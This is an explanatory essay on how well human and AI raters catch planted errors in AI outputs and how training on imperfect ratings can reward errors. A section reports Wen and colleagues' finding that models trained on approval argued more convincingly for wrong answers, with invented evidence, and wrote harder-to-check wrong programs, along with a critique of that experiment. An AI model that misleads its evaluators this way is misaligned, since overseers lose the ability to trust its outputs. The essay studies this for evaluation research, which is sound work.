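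The reviews were also very unstable. When a system reviewed a paper and a harmlessly altered copy, only 27 to 57% of the statements found in either review appeared in both. If a system pointed out one planted flaw in five, the effect could disappear in this variation. Later work suggests that something like this happened. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built a reviewer that logs the claims it still has to check and consults the log as it reads. In a test on logical errors from the same benchmark, its reviews named 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems. Reviewers can therefore mention some broken arguments while their overall judgement, on average, barely changes.

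### People rating chatbot answers

Raters of chatbot answers usually give a score or a preference instead of a list of errors, so researchers have to work out which errors influenced them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this for 900 texts, mostly written by language models. One group of crowd workers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

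Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the user's request lowered it much less. For someone relying on a news summary, a false statement is arguably worse than a refusal, because after a refusal they know to look elsewhere. But refusals are easier to notice. Crowd workers' agreement on whether a text contained a refusal was 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. Harmful content and poor grammar had no measurable effect on the scores, but each occurred in under 1% of the texts, too few to show how raters would react to them.

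A small effect on the score can mean that raters didn't notice an error, or that they noticed it and didn't mind. A second experiment gave evidence that raters missed many errors. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer in an assertive or a hesitant tone, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for hesitant ones. Confident wording therefore made errors harder to notice, though no less serious.

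Raters' general impression of an answer also affects how they judge particular errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different request. Raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. Similarly, the reviewers in Emerson's experiment found more fault with a paper whose results were less exciting.

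The models in the study are now old, and the errors occurred naturally rather than being planted. More recent work with planted errors distinguishes more directly between whether a rater notices an error and whether the rater counts it against the output. In Ghafouri's study, for example, some AI judges acknowledged a contradiction and still passed the record as safe.

### Code reviewers and translators

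Evidence from code review is more limited. The CriticGPT study can't show whether severity affects catch rates, because its more severe bugs were also the ones selected for being hard to find.

What reviewers are looking for may affect whether they catch an error more than its severity does. In a 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues had 150 people, most of them experienced programmers, review code that contained security flaws. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw, and adding a checklist didn't significantly improve on this. The flaws were just as serious for reviewers who weren't asked to do this, so severity alone wasn't enough to make reviewers notice them reliably.

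Translation data give an indirect estimate of the catch rate. If two translators each independently find a share c of the errors in a text and mark nothing else, each will have marked a share c of the errors the other found, so the overlap between their marks estimates the catch rate. By this reasoning, the overlap (F1) that Almaghout and colleagues found on the 2023 competition texts would put the gap in catch rate between major and minor errors at about 12 points, close to the gap for Baxt's reviewers. The estimate is rough because translators also disagree about severity and tend to find the same easy errors, and in Apple's own set the gap was reversed.

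### How much depends on the definition of "serious"

The comparisons that give separate figures for two grades don't all point the same way.

| Comparison | What separated the grades | Serious | Minor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt's journal reviewers | The researchers' judgement | 34% | 23% | +11 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Blatant against subtle | 56% | 41% | +15 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | Blatant against subtle | 67% | 51% | +16 |
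| Zubeldia and colleagues, general issues, astrophysics | Mostly misleading against cosmetic | 41% | 54% | −13 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, general issues, machine learning | Mostly misleading against cosmetic | 45% | 71% | −26 |

Raters catch serious errors more often than minor ones when the severity grade also reflects how easy an error is to see, as it does for Zubeldia's blatant errors and may have done for Baxt's major ones. The pattern can reverse when the minor errors are typos and the serious ones require a reader to compare two parts of a text. The results for reversed trends and broken arguments fit this explanation, but they came from older models, and neither study calculated catch rates by severity.

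However severity is defined, raters missed many of the serious errors in every study, and catch rates varied a great deal with who was reviewing and what they had been asked to look for, often more than with severity. Raters missed about two thirds of the major errors in the medical journals, and a third or more of the blatant ones in the benchmark with the newest models, on average.

None of these experiments varied consequence while holding visibility fixed. The Halvorin answer could be adapted to do this. Suppose the parent's child weighs 20 kg, and the answer also gives the dose for a 25 kg child: "A 20 kg child needs 300 mg. A 25 kg child needs 375 mg." A researcher could raise the 300 mg to 360 mg in one copy and the 375 mg to 450 mg in another. Both altered doses would be 20% too high, appear in the same kind of sentence and take the same kind of multiplication to check, but only the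 first would change how much medicine the parent's child gets. If raters caught that error more often, whichever sentence came first, the likely reason would be that they paid more attention to the dose for the parent's child.

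## Why verdicts on rater reliability depend on which errors were planted

Two studies can test the same two raters, measure everything correctly, and still disagree about which is more reliable. This happens when the raters are good at catching different grades of error and the two studies plant those grades in different proportions.

### One pair of raters, two error mixes

Suppose rater X concentrates on whether an answer is right, while rater Y reads like a proofreader.

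| Grade of error | Rater X catches | Rater Y catches |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 20% | 70% |
| Local | 50% | 50% |
| Answer-changing | 90% | 60% |

One team plants 60 cosmetic errors, 30 local ones and 10 answer-changing ones. Rater X catches 12 + 15 + 9 = 36 of the 100 and rater Y catches 42 + 15 + 6 = 63, so the team recommends Y. Another team plants 10 cosmetic errors, 30 local ones and 60 answer-changing ones. X catches 2 + 15 + 54 = 71 and Y catches 7 + 15 + 36 = 58, so this team recommends X.

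The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. An overall catch rate is an average of the rates for each grade, with the error mix as the weights.
2. Raters differ in which grades they catch best.
3. Researchers choose the error mix, usually without knowing how often each grade occurs in real outputs.
4. The researchers' choice can therefore decide which rater looks more reliable.

The claim that raters differ in this way is the weakest step in the argument. In Baxt's experiment with journal reviewers, the people who caught the most major errors also caught the most minor ones, which suggests that human raters differ mainly in overall care. A rater who catches more errors of every grade ranks higher whatever the mix of errors. But X's catch rate rises from 36% to 71% between the two studies, so a pass mark such as "at least 60%" is meaningless unless the researcher also states the mix.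 Rankings are more likely to reverse among AI reviewers, because they can be instructed to ignore minor errors.

Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing a catch rate for each grade, though graders' mistakes will make those rates look more alike than they are. Someone choosing between X and Y also needs to know the mix of errors in the outputs the rater will check, and how much harm each kind of miss would do. In this example, X does better only if answer-changing errors outnumber cosmetic ones by more than five to three.

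### The mix that occurs naturally

The obvious remedy is to plant errors in their natural proportions, but few researchers have measured those proportions. In one of the larger attempts, *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers from three leading machine-learning venues. One step listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and another removed false alarms. The checker marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious.

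The checker found 4.7 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 99% of the papers. Depending on the venue, 24 to 36% of papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263. They rated 86 of the 263 as substantive and the checker rated 76, with 62 rated substantive by both. The kappa between the researchers and the checker was 0.66.

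A third of the confirmed mistakes were therefore substantive by the human count, but this overstates the share across all papers, because the team drew the 60 papers from those with at least one substantive mistake. About 27% of all the papers had a substantive mistake, and the examined papers averaged 1.3 confirmed substantive mistakes each by the checker's labels, which gives a rough estimate of 0.34 per paper overall. If 83% of all reported mistakes are real, as in the examined papers, there are about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. Roughly 9% of real mistakes would then be substantive, which is close to the mix that made X look unreliable.

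That figure could be too high or too low. The checker ignored typos and grammar, so a full count would include many more cosmetic errors. It also caught only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in their own papers, and it may miss serious mistakes more often than trivial ones. The definition of "substantive" is broader than "answer-changing". One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs of items when it was about 0.3 million. Both the checker and the human reviewer called this substantive because it could mislead readers, but correcting the number would not change the paper's results, so the error would probably count as local under a repair test.

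The mix differs in other kinds of work. In Asgari's clinical notes, 19% of GPT-4's errors were major, while in Schmidtová's hotel blurbs only two of 28 errors had a high impact. The mix probably also changes with each new model, since training removes some errors faster than others. A researcher without a sample of natural errors from the same task can calculate the overall catch rate under several plausible mixes and report whether the ranking of raters changes.

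### Noticing, reporting and marking down

Even a perfect match between the planted and natural mixes wouldn't show that a rater who passes over an error has failed. That depends on the rater's task:

1. A rater who judges how useful an answer is should lower the score only for flaws that make it less useful.
2. Some planted errors leave the answer just as useful. A parent can follow the Halvorin answer with "Halvroin" in it as easily as the correct one.
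3. A rater can therefore notice such an error and rightly leave the score alone.
4. A researcher who counts every unchanged score as a miss will count some correct judgements as failures.

This argument could excuse any careless rater, because someone who never read the name of the medicine also leaves the score unchanged. A researcher can tell careful raters from careless ones by measuring separately whether they notice an error, report it and lower the score for it. The rater first scores the answer for usefulness, then lists every flaw in it, however small. Finally, the researcher points to the altered passage, or to a sound passage as a control, and asks whether it is correct. Scoring comes first because people who have just listed flaws will probably give a lower score.

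Suppose 100 raters read the Halvorin answer with the misspelling and another 100 read the one with the wrong dose. Every rater who reads an intact copy gives it full marks.

| | Misspelling | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Gave less than full marks | 10 | 45 |
| Listed the flaw when asked for every flaw | 55 | 50 |
| Recognised it as wrong when shown the passage | 98 | 80 |

The lists show that the raters noticed the misspelling slightly more often than the wrong dose but thought it didn't matter, which is why the scores alone suggest that they hardly see misspellings. The last row separates the people who overlooked the wrong dose from the 20 who looked straight at it and couldn't tell it was wrong. More time might help those who overlooked it, but the 20 need to know how to calculate the dose.

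Whether a rater reports a flaw is a separate decision again. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made that decision for an AI model that reviews changes to software. A finding is worth reporting if this quantity is positive:

probability that it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − probability that it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

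Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that a code comment contains a typo. Fixing it would save someone one minute of confusion, checking the report takes two minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The expected value of reporting it is 0.95 × 1 − 2 − 0.05 × 5 = −1.3 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing. Now suppose the reviewer is only 30% sure that a change will delete data, but catching this would save 300 minutes and checking takes ten. The expected value is 0.3 × 300 − 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 76.5 minutes. The reviewer should therefore report the possible data loss and not the near-certain typo, but in a study that planted typos, this would look like poor performance.

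Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a personal research notebook. They also varied the reviewer's instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. As the instructions loosened, the reviewer caught a larger share of errors, but its reports became less trustworthy. A low catch rate for trivial errors may therefore reflect the instructions rather than the reviewer's ability to detect them.

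### A second look at "flawless" answers

In practice, raters do overlook errors that they would mark down if they saw them. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review a large number of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

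The reviewers who lowered the rating evidently thought the flaw mattered, so the first raters had probably failed to notice it. The other 76% of cases are harder to interpret, because CriticGPT may have invented the problem or found a real flaw too small to affect the rating.

The difference between 24% and 6% also overstates how much the critiques helped people find flaws. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and those are more likely to be flawed. Suppose 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers (6%) have a serious flaw that any second rater would spot. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60, reviewers will mark down 60 of 250, or 24%, even if its critiques don't help them. A cleaner test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters and show the critiques to only one.

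### How the costs of mistakes set a threshold

Raters are rarely certain that a passage is wrong, so they need a threshold for how suspicious a passage has to look before they report it. Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, gives a rule for the best threshold. Let q be the probability that the passage is wrong, given everything the rater has seen. Let M be the cost of missing a real error and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Reporting the passage costs (1 − q) × F on average, and staying silent costs q × M. The rater should therefore report it when

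q > F ÷ (F + M).

The threshold is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad.

The rule also depends on how common errors are. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the full calculation, which adds up the value of catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes, each multiplied by how often it happens. For a rater with the costs above, it leads to this rule: report the passage if the evidence is more than

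(share of sound passages ÷ share of flawed passages) × (F ÷ M)

times as likely to come from a flawed passage as from a sound one.

This example shows how much the stakes can change a catch rate. Suppose 10% of passages are flawed. The rater's suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of passage, centered two standard deviations higher for flawed passages than for sound ones. The rater's ability to tell the two apart is the same in every row.

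| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Report if the probability of an error is above | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 85% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 58% |

The top row could describe misspellings and the bottom row overdoses. A rater who follows the rule will miss most of the misspellings but catch nearly all the overdoses, so a study that planted only misspellings would find the rater very unreliable.

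The share of flawed passages in the study has a similar effect. If half the passages are flawed instead of 10%, the best rater in the second row catches 84% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 16%. A rater who realizes that a test is full of planted errors should lower the threshold for flagging a passage, and so will catch a larger share of errors in the test than in everyday work.

Human raters probably follow this rule only loosely. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments don't easily adjust their thresholds to the actual payoffs. A low catch rate for trivial errors therefore doesn't prove that raters set a sensible threshold, since they may not have been paying attention. The false-alarm rate helps to distinguish these explanations. Raters who have raised their threshold for spelling should rarely flag correct words as misspelled, while inattentive raters may miss many errors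 and still flag correct ones.

How much misses and false alarms matter also depends on how the ratings are used. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a checker used during training can be over-sensitive, because it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Programmers stop using a reviewer that bothers them with false alarms, so OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in the version it released. The team warns against using one checker for both purposes, partly because a model trained to pass an over-sensitive checker may start writing over-cautious code. The same planted-error results can therefore qualify a checker for training and disqualify it for release.

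Nobody seems to know how readily an AI critic should report possible bugs when it helps people rate training data. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that critics which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They could adjust this tradeoff by adding a length bonus when selecting among candidate critiques. Finding the best setting would have required collecting ratings and training a separate model at each one, which was too expensive.

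### Measures weighted by outcome

A researcher who knows the grades can give more weight to errors that matter more:

severity-weighted catch rate = total weight of the planted errors that the rater reported ÷ total weight of the planted errors that the rater was shown.

Suppose cosmetic, local and answer-changing errors have weights of 1, 5 and 25, MQM's default points for minor, major and critical errors. In the mix of 60 cosmetic, 30 local and 10 answer-changing errors, X scores 312 of 460 points (68%) and Y scores 267 (58%). In the mix with 60 answer-changing errors, X scores 86% and Y scores 59%. X now scores higher in both mixes, which is reassuring if the weights are right. But in the first mix, X wins only if an answer-changing error counts for more than ten cosmetic ones, so the weights need their own justification, such as an estimate of how much each error would harm the reader.

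Another measure ignores everything except wrong outcomes:

share of wrong answers approved = wrong answers that the rater approved ÷ wrong answers that the rater was shown.

If each answer contains one planted error, and raters reject an answer whenever they spot an answer-changing error, X approves 10% of the wrong answers and Y approves 40%. These shares don't depend on how many cosmetic errors the researcher planted. Wen and colleagues use this measure and call it the human false positive rate, where "positive" means the rater approved the answer, so a false positive is a missed error. When they compared a model before and after training, they counted only the questions that both versions had answered wrongly, so the two rates covered the same questions.

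The share of wrong answers a rater approves should be read alongside the share of right answers the rater rejects, because a rater who rejects everything approves no wrong answers. Neither share measures local errors, which matter in a proof or in advice that somebody will reuse. Nor does either show why a rater approved a wrong answer. The rater may have guessed, and when there are only two possible answers, a rater who guesses will approve about half of the wrong ones.

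Catching more errors also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. McAleese and colleagues assumed it would lead to better ratings for training, but they tested raters' verdicts directly too. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly.

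McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they sampled ChatGPT many times to find suitable solutions but used only one critique of each. Even so, the result is a reason to measure reviewers' verdicts as well as how many errors they catch. A reviewer can list three real flaws in the correct solution, miss the fatal flaw in the incorrect one, and choose the wrong solution despite a high catch rate.

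### Which errors training can make more common

Not every error that raters miss matters equally when developers train a model on the ratings:

1. Training makes an output more common if it earns a higher reward than the alternatives.
2. An error that raters notice and mark down lowers the reward.
3. An error that raters don't mark down raises the reward only if it helps the model in some other way, for example by making an argument more convincing or by avoiding a difficult step.
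4. Training therefore makes an error more common only if raters fail to penalise it and it also pays off for the model.

A misspelling such as "Halvroin" doesn't increase a model's reward in training, even if no rater spots it. An invented statistic might increase the reward considerably, because it makes a wrong answer sound authoritative. A study that finds raters miss 80% of invented statistics is therefore much more useful for predicting the effects of training than one that finds they miss 80% of misspellings.

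Errors can do damage without becoming more common. If raters never penalise a mistake, training doesn't remove it, and a medical assistant that gives a wrong dose in 1% of answers can keep doing so. This is a reason to care about consequence, because a misspelling that persists in 1% of answers does little harm. Training could also reinforce an error that no human rater rewards, because the reward usually comes from a reward model, which only approximates the raters. If sloppy answers happened to be the friendly ones in its training data, the reward model might give higher scores to sloppiness. Researchers can test for this by giving the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in the planted error and checking whether the flawed one ever gets the higher score.

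Training can also make raters look worse by changing the mix of errors, even if the raters themselves don't change. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones per thousand answers, and raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If training removes each kind of error at the rate raters catch it, 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain, and the raters catch 8 + 8 = 16 of the 50, or 32%. The model now makes half as many errors, but a larger share of them are subtle.

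### A training experiment and its critics

In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers approved rose in all three set-ups they tested, each with a different source of reward.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long stories | Model trained on judgements of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
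| Questions about long stories | Model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Short programs | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in as much effort after the models' training as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The outputs had changed as the argument predicts. Models argued for wrong answers with more consistent logic and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead of for pleasing an imperfect judge. Correctness improved, and people approved its wrong answers far less often.

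Later work casts doubt on whether the cause was ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to a few hundred before giving them to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right.

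Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%), whereas in their copy of the original set-up it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell, so the newer model and other changes account for part of the difference.

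The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human part of the experiment. For the programs, they found two faults but didn't test how much either affected the result. The experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards denser code that people find harder to read. They say the original paper's first author defended not giving the reward model the story by arguing that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say that this has happened in a commercial system trained on users' feedback.

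The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but they are much weaker evidence that normal training would have produced those answers. Both experiments fit the argument about which errors earn reward. A model that can't find the right answer gains only by arguing well for a guess, while one that can find it gains more by being right, at least when the reward model can recognise a right answer. A study of raters should therefore plant the persuasive errors that a model would make on questions it can't answer, since training is likely to encourage those.

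### The case for planting cosmetic errors

If cosmetic errors change nothing, researchers could simply leave them out. There are three reasons to keep some.

The best reason to plant misspellings is that they test attention. Spotting a misspelled medicine takes no expert knowledge, and nobody will dispute that it is wrong. If a rater who was asked to list every flaw misses ten misspellings out of ten, they probably weren't reading closely. Catching all ten doesn't show that a rater read closely, because someone can correct every comma without checking a single calculation. Missing them also doesn't show inattention in raters like X, who read carefully for substance and ignore the rest. Planting an obvious false statement, such as "a 20 kg child weighs less than a 10 kg child", would test attention without penalising people for ignoring spelling.

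Small flaws also add up. One wrong cross-reference wastes a minute of a reader's time, but forty can make a manual useless, and a parent may ignore the correct dose in a leaflet because it is full of misspellings. If each of 50 small flaws independently has a 1% chance of misleading a reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This is a reason to plant a cluster of small flaws and run the repair test on all of them together, but it doesn't justify counting each misspelling as one error alongside an overdose.

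The remaining reason is that raters seldom know which errors will have consequences. The paper that overstated the size of its dataset by a factor of 100 still had sound results, but the error could waste weeks for a researcher who planned to reuse the data. The threshold rule can handle this uncertainty if the rater uses the average loss over all the likely readers. If one reader in twenty would lose 100 minutes because of an error and the others nothing, the average loss from missing it is five minutes, which may be enough to justify reporting it. This is a good reason to plant local errors, since any false claim might matter to someone, but a weaker reason to plant cosmetic errors, which by definition change no claims.

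If the instructions ask raters to report every flaw, it is worth planting a few cosmetic errors and calculating a separate catch rate for them. If the instructions ask only whether the answer is useful, a missed misspelling shouldn't count against a rater.
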